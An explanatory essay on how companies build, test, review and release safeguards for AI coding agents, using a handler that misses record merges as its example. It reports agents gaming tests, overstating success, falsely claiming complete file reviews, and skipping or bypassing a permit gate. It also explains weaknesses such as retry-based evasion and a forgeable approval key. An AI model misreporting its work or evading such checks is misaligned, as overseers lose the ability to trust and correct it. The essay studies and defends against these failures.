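Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's satisfaction score is circular, since the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Having a person test someone else's code is useful because the tester brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes. When one model both writes and judges the code, those differences shrink, and more varied tests cannot fully make up for that. The article also predicts that agents will find ways to score well without doing what users need, and describes "return true" as a crude early example.

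The objection is stronger against the judge than against the scenarios, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. The article says at one point that no human wrote the tests, but elsewhere it describes humans curating the test scenarios, and StrongDM also describes people defining the scenarios that the software must handle. A manager who writes a scenario about duplicate accounts adds knowledge that the agents lacked.

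The satisfaction score can also miss a safeguard's failures. A customer who wanted one account and now has one is satisfied, even if the agent merged two records without an employee's approval. A model asked whether the user got what they needed could reasonably count this as a success. Averaging the scores also hides misses, because if one scenario in a hundred involves a merge, a handler that misses every merge could still score 99%. Comparing the database before and after avoids both problems because it applies the rule directly, without a model's judgment.

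*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* comes closest to a reply and accepts much of the criticism, although it doesn't mention Stanford. It says an agent that writes both the code and the test that grades it "will quietly cheat", so a team must prevent the agent from accessing the validator. It also acknowledges that a verifier can check the wrong thing, that agents can learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and that a twin can stop matching the real service.

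Keeping the validator out of the agent's reach is a decent way to prevent cheating, but it doesn't help if the author and the judge both honestly regard a merge as an edit. The closest the essay comes to addressing this is saying that people decide what should exist and what evidence would convince them.

Two of the team's three founders have since left StrongDM to start a company that helps others adopt the method, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026). They now have a commercial interest in the method, so independent measurements would be worth more than further accounts from them.

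### Why a report of success is not a test result

A tester agent usually finishes with a message such as "all tests pass and every tool is covered". The model writes this message, and it can be wrong even if the tests are real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the record of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

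In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the error, the most common problem was overstated success. Often the agent had done real work and run real tests, as in these three cases:

- An agent added a filter to keep certain sessions off a list, and the tests passed. Under one condition, the program returned before it had collected the data the filter needed, so it filtered out nothing.
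- An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result belonged to an older version.
- A plug-in passed a test against a simulated client. The agent reported that it should start normally, and it hung as soon as the user tried it.

A handler could fail in all three ways. The filter is an especially close parallel because it worked on the test cases but did nothing on another case.

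Agents used as testers also claim to have read files they haven't. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted within their input limits. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

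Smyth and colleagues made the five review tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate the problem for a handler with only a few tools. The problem is still relevant to merge_records, since a tester might report having checked every tool without ever opening the documentation for that one. The harness logs which files an agent opened, and a script can compare the log with the agent's report.

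False reports by coding agents tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. An agent's admission that something doesn't work is therefore fairly good evidence, much stronger than its claim of success.

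The feedback agents receive may explain part of this. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. A wrong field name produced an error message at once, but breaking a company policy produced none. An unapproved merge is the same kind of mistake, because the tool returns a normal result and nothing in the agent's session indicates a problem.

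An agent's stated confidence is not a reliable check on its work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model, and all of them overestimated their chances. Those models are now old, so the size of the error may have changed. A second model that reads the log does better, but it still misses some false claims. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for unfaithful claims, and it found 60% of them when simply asked and 87% when given checks based on the known kinds of false claim.

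The test result should therefore come from the program that runs the tests, on a machine where the development agents can't edit the output. Jarmak recommends tying each result to the exact version of the work, the version of the tests and the environment they ran in. For the customer-records handler, the test record could also list every tool the governed agent has and how many tests call it. For the original suite, that list would show that no tests call merge_records.

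## The human decision to ship

When the agents have finished, a person has to decide whether to ship the new customer-records handler. Suppose that person is the company's head of operations, who knows the business well but reads code slowly and has plenty of other work. She receives a page of code, two agents' reports and a test record.

Most of the evidence about such decisions comes from ordinary software. One case study covers backups, monitors and audits, which are closer to safeguards.

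### Reading, approving and releasing

Companies use the word "approval" for acts with very different consequences. An engineer who reads the handler to look for faults changes nothing in the live system. An employee who approves the removal of record 17 can affect only that record by mistake. When the head of operations releases the handler, she decides what happens to every removal the customer-service agent attempts from then on, and a mistake lasts until somebody notices it.

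A person can do one of these well without doing the others. An engineer can check every line and still not know that the company counts a merge as a deletion. The head of operations can make a sound decision from good test evidence without reading the code. But on GitHub, one "Approve" button often covers both reading the code and agreeing to release it, and the record doesn't show whether the person who pressed it read anything.

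People can also approve a plan. In the plan mode that Anthropic recommends in its playbook, Claude can read the codebase but can't edit it until an engineer accepts a written plan. In auto mode, Claude then makes the edits without asking about each one. The question of merges is easy to raise during planning because nobody has written any code yet. But an accepted plan isn't evidence that the finished handler works, so somebody still has to decide whether to ship it.

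### The evidence for a release

A proposed change should arrive with evidence such as tests and manual checks, Osmani (2026) argues, so that people can use the review to consider risk, intent and accountability. For the corrected handler, the evidence could fit on one sheet:

| Item | Entry for the corrected handler |
|---|---|
| The rule in plain words | No AI agent may remove a customer record from the live database, by deletion, merge or any other means, unless an employee has approved the removal of that record. |
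| The change | The old handler checked only delete_record. The new one also checks merge_records and blocks any tool that nobody has classified. If the handler fails, the harness blocks the call. |
| Tests that failed before and pass now | An unapproved merge removed a record under the old handler and doesn't under the new one. A deletion went ahead while the approval system was down, and now stops. |
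| Actions not covered | The marketing team's agent can also remove records, and it runs in a different harness without this handler. |
| Unresolved objections | The reviewer thinks add_note can overwrite a whole record. The author disagrees. Nobody has tried it. |
| The way back | An engineer can restore the old handler in a minute, but that reopens the gap for merges. A trial restore of the customer database worked on Monday. |

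The list of uncovered actions is probably the most useful entry and the hardest to write, because an agent can't list actions it hasn't thought of. The tool-by-tool test record can fill in part of the list if a script extends the record to every agent with database access. The head of operations should be more suspicious of an empty list than of a long one.

The last entry needs two parts because restoring the old handler doesn't bring back removed records. If the new handler lets some removals through, the company also needs the backup.

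The entries on the sheet should come from different sources. The manager supplies the rule, the program that runs the tests supplies the results, and a script copies the objections word for word from the reviewer's report. If the author agent writes the whole sheet, its explanation may sway the reader before she has looked at anything else.

Like the test results, the sheet has to name the exact version it describes. Osmani (2026) reports in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles failed checks, review comments and conflicts after someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent may update the pull request before its author returns to it. This saves time, but a sheet written in the morning may describe code that an agent has replaced by the afternoon. A script can compare the version named on the sheet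 with the version about to be released, and block the release if they differ.

### Ship, observe, return or reject

The head of operations has four options, and the old handler stays in force under all but one of them.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Unapproved merges in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The evidence is good enough and the new handler is better than the old one | The new handler blocks them |
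| Observe only | The main worry is false blocks, and real traffic would show how many there are | They go ahead, and the new handler records them |
| Return | The change has a specific fault that the author can fix | They go ahead until a corrected version arrives |
| Reject | The company doesn't want this change at all | They go ahead until someone proposes a different fix |

She should compare the new handler with the one it replaces. Neither checks add_note, so the objection about it is not a reason to wait. Shipping the new handler stops the unapproved merges and leaves the add_note problem unchanged. She can ship it and have someone try the overwrite on a copy of the database the same day.

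The new handler blocks nothing in observe-only mode, so the old one has to keep running alongside it to protect the company against plain deletions during the trial. She could also split the change by shipping the check on merges now and having the rule for unclassified tools only record what it would block for a week, since that rule is the most likely to stop harmless work.

When a reviewer returns a change for more work, she should name a specific failure, such as "an approval for record 17 also let record 18 through". If she only asks for a more robust handler, the agent that wrote it has nothing to test against. She should reject a change that works as intended but shouldn't exist, such as a proposal to add merge_records to the list of safe tools because blocked merges keep customer requests from finishing. She should also write down why she rejected it, or another session may well propose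 the same thing later.

### Forty changes a day

Suppose agents propose 40 changes a day across all the company's software, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, which is longer than a working day. If the head of operations has two hours a day for reviews, she can either review eight changes for 15 minutes each and skip the other 32, or spend three minutes on each of the 40. In three minutes she could read a release sheet but would have little time to question it.

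Fifteen minutes is probably too short for reading a large change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study in which one developer reported that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 500 lines an hour, reading that much would take 20 to 40 hours.

Anthropic produces far more code changes than people could read. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that daily changes to the codebase shared by most of the company rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reading 30,000 changes at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, a full working day for more than 900 people.

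AI reviewers are cheaper. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the average price of its code review service at $15 to $25 a review, so reviewing 40 changes a day would cost $600 to $1,000. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* also describes using Claude Code or Codex to triage batches of incoming pull requests. This helps a person choose which changes to look at, but doesn't settle how many to look at.

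### When developers inspect an agent's work

Experienced developers seem to put much of their oversight effort in before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents at work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. The researchers describe this oversight as efficient rather than perfect. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

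In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with their usual agents on tasks of about 40 minutes, then had them draw their workflow. The diagrams included stages for planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing and fixing things by hand. The researchers then looked at Reddit discussions, where developers described coping with the burden of supervision by concentrating on the plan, passing some of the checking to other agents, and turning repeated instructions into reusable files.

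Working on a safeguard early is useful, up to a point. The manager's list of decided cases, for example, is a reusable file that settles the question of merges before anyone writes code. Habitually trusting passing tests is much riskier, since the first handler also passed its tests.

Neither study shows how people release safeguards. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the 19 observed developers worked on projects such as games, dashboards and a blog. The interviewees were also heavy users at well-resourced companies, so less experienced teams may inspect less, or less well.

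### How the Claude Code team reviews code

Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that verification, code review and security have replaced writing code as the bottleneck for the team that builds Claude Code. A member of the team told Willison that an internal agent lands 65% of the product-engineering team's pull requests. According to Wang, the team wants most changes to go in with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in incidents or in changes that the team has to undo.

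Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and there is a separate security review. An open finding from either review stops the change. A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists the tiers:

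| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still trigger human review when the tier doesn't require it. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, and the team can switch them off quickly.

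From June to September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is a good result, but Anthropic is reporting on its own process, and better models may explain part of the improvement. The total number of reverted changes may still have risen. If the number of accepted changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the total would have risen by 20%.

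The team says it has no circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes in without human approval, @IT reports. For now, each change's author and a weekly on-call engineer watch the figures, and someone has to notice a bad trend and act on it.

In one of the team's anecdotes, an internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer had been finding old problems a few at a time. After the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%. But a reviewer that misses so much in the first round can also give a faulty handler a clean review in that round.

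The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has a similar arrangement. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator that approves clean code and blocks changes with serious problems.

### Practitioners' objections

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer and voter in Anthropic's process is Claude, so the five votes may share a blind spot. He searched his own logs and found 51 reviews that a model from another company had done after Claude. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug.

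He rightly calls these numbers a signal, not a benchmark. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also judged which findings were real and discarded about a quarter. One of the bugs was in a safeguard, though. A pre-release check accepted an empty source of passwords and keys, so the release went ahead with outdated ones.

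paddo still considers Anthropic's process better than his own in some ways. It limits the number of review rounds, tests the reviewer against past incidents and keeps people involved in risky areas, whereas most of his own projects have no human reviewer apart from him.

The post also drew attention for its claim that nobody on the team has, or needs, a complete mental model of Claude Code. Engineers who want to understand part of it ask Claude to explain it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that practitioners are testing the claim. The claim is plausible for a product of that size, but a handler is small enough for one person to understand completely without asking the model that wrote it.

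### What one operator could see

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman without formal software training who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with notes. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

She couldn't usefully read the code, so she kept control in other ways. She approved the approach before the agent built anything. Tests and a separate reviewing agent then checked the change, and she tried it herself on a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to live data.

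This worked well for anything she could try out, such as a page or a booking. The clearest failures were in things she could only learn about from other software:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and reported no failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks dropped out of the total.
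- A monitor mistook long-running work for a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The third failure is easy to reproduce with the customer-records tests. If 20 tests should run but only 12 do, and all 12 pass, the report shows 100%. A release sheet should therefore give the number of tests that should have run as well as the number that passed. Reviews can also be incomplete. Cloudflare's system continues a review if it can't fetch a template during set-up, which is reasonable for most code, but whoever releases a safeguard should know that the template was missing.

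The operator learned not to trust a test "just because it passes" and had the agents recreate a failure to see whether the test would catch it. Ferris and Bonilla compared her existing checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that the checks covered 69 of the 84 items. That is respectable for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure.

This is one case, with one operator who had helped design the process she was describing. The reviewing agents also ran on the same family of models as the builder. Still, failures in a safeguard, like failures in the backups, are harder to see in normal use than failures in the booking page. The head of operations can check for herself by running the dummy-record test on a copy of the system, with a merge instead of a deletion, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading any code.

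### Execution, review and decision-making

Pistillo and colleagues divide the work that AI companies hand over to agents into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making includes setting direction and authorising important steps. In the customer example, the author agent executes and the other agents review. The manager sets direction by writing the rule, and the head of operations authorises the release.

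They report that agents at the leading AI companies already do most of the execution and much of the review, while people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. In their summary, they say that decisions on safety and deployment are increasingly passing to agents, and they cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure doesn't count release decisions, so it is weak support for the claim.

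Anthropic's automated monitors of agents' behaviour flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's monitoring system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

These percentages describe the review of transcripts, not code. A transcript records what an agent did during a session, whether or not it produced code, and the monitors look for harmful behaviour. A person might read every line of a handler without seeing the transcript of the session in which the agent wrote it. Because the figures are low, a company can't count on somebody reading the transcript and noticing a problem that the code reviewers missed.

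### Risk tiers or a person for every safeguard change

The case for deciding by risk starts with the ten hours. In its playbook, Anthropic reserves human review for regulated and critical code, and warns that otherwise the queue grows or code ships without proper review. Pistillo and colleagues also say that the volume of AI-written work pushes people to rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more agents. Someone who has clicked through 38 harmless changes is unlikely to study the next one closely. Waiting for a person also delays corrections.

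This approach suits safeguards less well than product features, partly because the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. For example, adding merge_records to the list of safe tools takes a single line, so a classifier could easily rate the change as low-risk.

The Claude Code team also uses reverts and incidents to tell when review has become too light. Missed blocks rarely show up in those figures, so a team that watched nothing else could see them improve while its handlers missed more and more. Fast rollback, the team's final safeguard, doesn't restore customer records.

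The strongest argument for involving a person every time is that it may take very little time. Suppose two of the 40 daily changes touch a safeguard. Reviewing them for 30 minutes each, twice the earlier allowance, takes one hour a day, and the company can sort the other 38 by risk. A script like Arnold's can pick out the two by the files they touch.

That answer doesn't work for a company that changes its safeguards 20 times a day. Such a company would have to separate changes that can only block more from changes that might allow more. Mistakes in the first kind are soon noticed. The second kind always needs a person's approval, and so should any change whose effect is unclear. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening the oversight of AI agents, along with deploying a model, among the decisions whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse. They have much larger systems in mind, but moving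 merge_records to the safe list is a small decision of the same sort.

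## Changing safeguards while they are in force

The corrected handler goes into a system that is already running. Until it is released, the agents that write, review and test it work under the company's existing safeguards, which still have their faults. A new project may have no safeguards. Its team needs checks before it can safely let agents work unattended, but it wants agents to build those checks.

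The evidence on this problem comes from safety tooling, but there isn't much of it. It consists mainly of one project's plan, one developer's account of his own gate, and tests that developers ran on their own systems.

### Building the first checks

*Development Process*, the operating manual of a small project called the Trusted Rig, bases its whole order of work on this problem. The rig is a group of coding agents that is meant to eventually take programming tasks from a queue and complete them unsupervised. When the manual was written, the rig had nothing to block dangerous commands or stop an agent stuck in a loop, and its hook events could be lost without any record.

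The project solves this by letting agents help before it lets them work alone. In "pair mode", a person gives the agent one small task at a time and reads each result as it arrives, so they can stop a bad command within seconds. An unattended agent may write code for an hour, and only software can stop it. Agents can therefore help write the first safeguards as long as someone watches them work.

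| Stage | How the agents work | What the project requires before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | In pair mode only | The basic guards pass a manual audit and deliberate attempts to defeat them |
| Supervised | Unattended, but a person reviews every change | The coding agent has a measured record on three kinds of task, and the review agent has agreed with people at least 90% of the time over 50 changes |
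| Earned | Agents can merge low-risk changes, and people approve the rest | |

Someone tries to defeat the guards by running a forbidden command, cutting off the server that collects events to see whether any are lost, setting off a loop on purpose, and contacting an outside address that isn't on the permitted list.

During the supervised stage, the review agent comments on changes but can't delay them. The project first expected this stage to take two to three months, then raised the estimate to three to six months because one or two people would probably merge only three to eight changes a week.

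A review agent could meet the 90% agreement threshold by approving everything. If people accept 46 of the 50 changes, such an agent agrees with them 92% of the time. It would be better to count how many of their rejections the agent matches. The project also gives an agent more freedom on a kind of task after 20 successful runs without a rollback, but 20 such runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. The manual is a plan and reports no results.

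### How one version governs the next

Once the first version of a safeguard exists, it can govern work on its successor. Call the safeguard in force version N and its replacement version N+1. Version N's checks and approval rules apply to every step in making N+1, and N+1 plays no part in its own approval. If N requires two approvals and N+1 would require only one, N+1 still needs two. The Trusted Rig applies this rule to its manual by requiring that any change to the process get the human approval that the current process prescribes.

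The role permissions described earlier must prevent the author agent from changing the rule files on its own. The protected files should include the handler, its tests, its settings entry and the release script, because a change to any of them can alter what the safeguard blocks or what reaches the live system.

Approval should apply to exact content. A release script can calculate a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes, and install only files whose hash matches the approved one. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on agents' tool calls, a user's consent covers one attempt, so an agent that retries a failed call needs consent again. An approval to release a handler should also cover only one release, so that no one can use an old approval to reinstall a version the company has since withdrawn.

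Observe-only mode comes next, but it has a serious limit. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, logging an action after it has happened helps auditors but can't prevent irreversible effects. Every unapproved merge that the handler merely records is a lost customer record. The log may also mislead in two ways:

- If the handler crashes, it records nothing, which looks the same as having no objections. The company should compare the number of calls the handler examined with the number in the harness's own log.
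- An agent may retry or switch to another tool after a block, and observe-only mode never blocks anything.

Gradual enforcement also works differently for safeguards than for features. The Trusted Rig sends 5% of traffic to a new version, then 25%, 50% and 100%, which limits the damage if the new version is bad. With the merge repair, the old version is the dangerous one, so enforcing the new version on 5% of traffic leaves 95% of unapproved merges unguarded. Splitting calls at random is worse, because an agent can retry. If the new handler checks a random half of calls, an agent that attempts the same merge three times has an 87.5% chance of getting it through. The company should therefore assign whole agents to the new version, not individual calls.

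The last requirement is a tested fallback. Restoring version N would reopen the gap for merges, so the company should also prepare a much simpler handler that blocks every removal by an agent, and test it before the release.

### The merge repair under this procedure

The company already knows about the gap, so it first removes merge_records from the customer-service agent's list of tools. This needs no new code and protects the records while the agents work on the repair.

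| Step | What happens | What lets the repair continue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The author agent edits a copy of the handler on a separate branch. Version N stays installed. | The tests pass, including new ones for merges |
| Approval | The head of operations approves one hash. The author then corrects an error message, which changes the hash and cancels the approval. | She approves the new hash |
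| First release | The handler blocks unapproved deletions and merges at once. It only records calls to tools that nobody has classified. | A week of records, with as many calls as the harness logged |
| Classification | The records show many calls to a harmless tool that sends receipts. Someone adds it to the safe list. | A person approves the addition |
| Full enforcement | Unclassified tools stop working for one agent, then for the others. | The false blocks are few enough to handle |

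The company returns merge_records to the agent after the first release, once a trial merge without approval fails.

Version N can apply only its existing checks, and none of its three original tests includes a merge, so the new test cases have to come from the manager's decisions or from an incident.

### Loosening a rule and tightening it

Let $A(P)$ again be the set of requests that a policy $P$ allows. A change is a pure tightening if

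$A(P_{N+1}) \subseteq A(P_N)$

which means that the new version allows nothing that the old one blocked. For some policy languages a solver can prove this. For a script, the company can run both versions on logged and invented requests and look for any that only the new version allows. This can reveal a loosening but can't rule one out.

The merge repair tightens the safeguard but also loosens it in one respect. The first handler blocked unapproved deletions in every database, while the corrected one allows them in the test database, as the rule permits. If its function for identifying the database mistakes the live database for the test one, the corrected handler will allow unapproved deletions that the first would have blocked. The company could release the test-database exemption separately, or review the whole repair as strictly as it would a loosening.

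Loosening should normally need more approval than tightening, because missed blocks are harder to notice than false ones and harder to undo.

But even a good safeguard causes false blocks, which cost money. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that infers their actions from their operating-system calls. On two benchmarks it caught every violation, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% to 5.0%, counting only runs whose actions it could model. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have 23 to 50 false alarms a day. If a false block costs $4 of someone's time and a wrongly removed record costs $400, tightening the safeguard costs more than it saves when it causes more than 100 false blocks for every wrongful removal it prevents.

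Some false blocks do serious harm. One might stop an agent from closing a stolen account, or delay a deletion that the law requires by a certain date. People also find ways around a safeguard that keeps stopping their work. Tightening a safeguard should therefore still need one person's approval, and that person should ask which urgent actions the change could stop. Loosening one in a way that could cause irreversible harm should need a second person's approval, such as that of the manager for customer data, but the company should set a deadline for the answer. The Trusted Rig sets a target of 24 business hours for deciding on changes that need human approval, with an alert after 48.

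### A gate that stood in the way of a repair

If the current version of a safeguard must approve each change, a version that wrongly rejects every change will also reject its own fix. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Christopher Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that did this and later obstructed an urgent repair to something else.

Meiklejohn uses coding agents to help develop Zabriskie, an app where fans chat during live concerts. He required every proposed change to include a permit, a small file that stated the scope of the change, rated its risk and pointed to evidence such as test results. An automated check looked for the permit before the change could be merged.

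By his count, agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times, and he responded with a series of patches. Many patches only added instructions for the agents, or checks that someone had to switch on in each copy of the project. One patch introduced two conflicting steps, so no change could pass. He doesn't give the total number of changes, so the failure rate is unknown.

Claude wrote most of the patches, in separate sessions, and Meiklejohn approved them, so the account is a rare direct example of agents building a safeguard that governs agents. Meiklejohn admits that he read the patches as if a sentence in a file constrained the system.

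The gate then worked as designed but let through a change that broke the app. The change, which added an animation, had a valid permit and passing tests, but the tests covered the page only while it was loading. Nearly every page crashed after it loaded, in the middle of a concert. Undoing the change by the normal route would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the permit gate and the tests, so Meiklejohn restored earlier versions directly through his hosting service.

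### What an emergency path needs

Meiklejohn got the app back because he could reach the hosting service without going through the gate. A company should set up such a path on purpose, and his account suggests most of what it needs:

- It works even if the gate, the tests and the agents are all out of order.
- It offers only a few actions that the team has tried in advance, such as switching an agent off or restoring a named version. New code still takes the normal route.
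- Only people can use it, with credentials that no agent can read.
- Each authorisation covers one action and soon expires, so the path doesn't become the usual way to release changes.
- It leaves a record outside the system under repair, and someone reviews every use the next day.

The Trusted Rig's plan is similar. In an emergency, a person first switches off the faulty feature, which should take about 30 seconds. If that fails, the rig restores the previous version in about five minutes. Nobody may release an improvised fix without the usual gradual rollout, and a destructive change still needs sign-off from both an agent and a person. A write-up and a new test follow within 24 hours. The manual also acknowledges that on a team of one or two, a single absence can hold up every change that needs human approval, so the company should know in advance who can stand in.

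Restoring a safeguard's previous version may be the wrong emergency action, as it would be after the merge repair. Switching to the simple handler that stops all removals by agents is safer. If a customer's record must be removed that day, an employee can do it by hand, because the rule restricts only agents.

### A control plane made of ordinary code

Several of Meiklejohn's patches failed because they depended on an agent choosing to cooperate. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) proposes moving such decisions into ordinary code that runs above the harness. The system, Rel(AI)Build, stores approved agent definitions with their hashes and won't install a definition that has changed or a read-only agent that requests shell access. It connects a list of dangerous commands to hook events, and it divides each project into phases, each of which can start only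 after the previous one has ended. It also hashes the specification at approval. A person has to step in after three automatic repairs fail.

Madatha tested the system with deliberate violations. It caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden commands. He says these tests don't measure how well the system works in the field, because he built the violations to match the detectors. In a separate trial on one small program, the system did not mark the work complete because one of 26 requirements had code but no registered test.

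Some parts of the system still depend on the agent or its account. The link between a requirement and the files that implement it exists only if the agent reports it, so the system can flag an unreported edit afterwards but can't prevent it. By default, any process under the same user account can read the key that protects the list of installed definitions and forge a valid stamp. That would include an agent working under an engineer's account.

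The system also measures how far an agent's instructions have drifted from the approved text. It divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in at least one of them. Adding one new word to a text with 100 distinct words gives a score of 100/101, or about 0.99, and the lowest alarm level starts below 0.80. One word added to a list of exceptions could therefore exempt merges without raising an alarm. The hash would detect that change, so a company should rely on the hash for safeguards.

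### Making the check impossible to leave out

Jascha Wanger, the only employee of the company ThirdKey, built the policy check into the program's structure. Wanger (2026) recounts in *The Only Human in the Company* how a fire in January 2025 destroyed his house and the private part of his software. The open-source part, an agent runtime called Symbiont, survived because it was public. He had agents rebuild the private part while Symbiont governed them.

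The design depends on types, the labels by which a compiler (the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) checks which values may go where. In outline:

```
observed = observe(input)
proposed = reason(observed)
approved = gate(proposed)    # the only source of an approved action
result   = act(approved)     # accepts nothing else
```

If a programmer or an agent writes "act(proposed)", the compiler rejects the program, so a version without the policy check can't run. Each step also uses up the value from the step before, which prevents code from swapping in a different action after approval.

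*Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that nine models made 263 forbidden tool calls in 874 adversarial runs and that none of the calls was executed. Five other tests confirmed that the compiler rejects programs that break the required sequence. All of these tests are the developer's own. The developer, Wanger, also reports that his most capable model found a gap in the part of the defence that relies on pattern matching.

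The preprint claims only that programs built on the runtime's public interface can't avoid the gate, and says that the design doesn't fix errors in the policy. According to the documentation for Symbiont's *symbi 1.14.1*, the gate now denies tool calls by default unless someone has configured a policy, but this default was introduced only after an audit. Under the earlier, permissive default, a program could pass every compiler check and send its tool calls through a gate that refused none of them.

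For the customer records, Symbiont's design would remove one of the two original faults. Every call to merge_records would reach the policy, whereas a hook whose matcher names only delete_record doesn't run on merges. But a policy that requires approval only for delete_record would still let the merge through. The control plane would have the same problem, because a matching hash shows only that the company installed the handler it approved, and that handler may not cover merges.

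*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by checking proofs about the policy when someone builds it. It also distinguishes a check that returns "false" from one that fails. Without that distinction, a rule such as "allow unless the record is protected" could grant permission when the look-up fails.

Neither design protects against an agent that can change the enforcing code. Wanger says that agents build the runtime too, so a person must still approve a new version of the gate under the old version.

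### What reading the source code cannot establish

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how an attacker could hide a backdoor from anyone reading the source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use each version to compile the next. An attacker could alter the compiler to add a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and to add both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling the altered version once, the attacker could delete the alterations from the source. The source of both programs would then look normal, but every new version of the compiler would still contain the alterations.

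Reading the customer-records handler also can't establish that the company runs the file somebody read, or that the harness and the programming language carry it out faithfully. Even with formal proof, users must still trust other parts of the system. *Agenra* (2026), which describes an authorisation system with a verified core, lists the translation of policies, the database queries and the compiler among these. The surrounding program must also carry out exactly the operation that the core checked.

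David A. Wheeler published an answer to Thompson in 2005 and expanded it in a 2009 dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, which someone supposedly produced by having it translate its own source code $s$, and let $T$ be an unrelated compiler. Then

$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s)$

$B_1$'s machine code will probably differ from $A$'s, because $T$ translates differently. But $B_1$ comes from the same source, so it should behave as an honest $A$ would. When $B_1$ then translates $s$, the result $B_2$ should match $A$ bit for bit. If it does, $A$ corresponds to its source code. $T$ can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden alterations as $A$. Translation also has to give the same output every time.

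The analogy with development agents fails at that last condition. Two models given the same rule will write different handlers, and even one model may write different handlers on two occasions, so a company cannot check a handler by comparing it bit for bit with another. It can compare the two handlers' verdicts instead, but both models may treat a merge as an edit and agree on the wrong answer. A model also has no readable source code from which someone could rebuild it and check the result.

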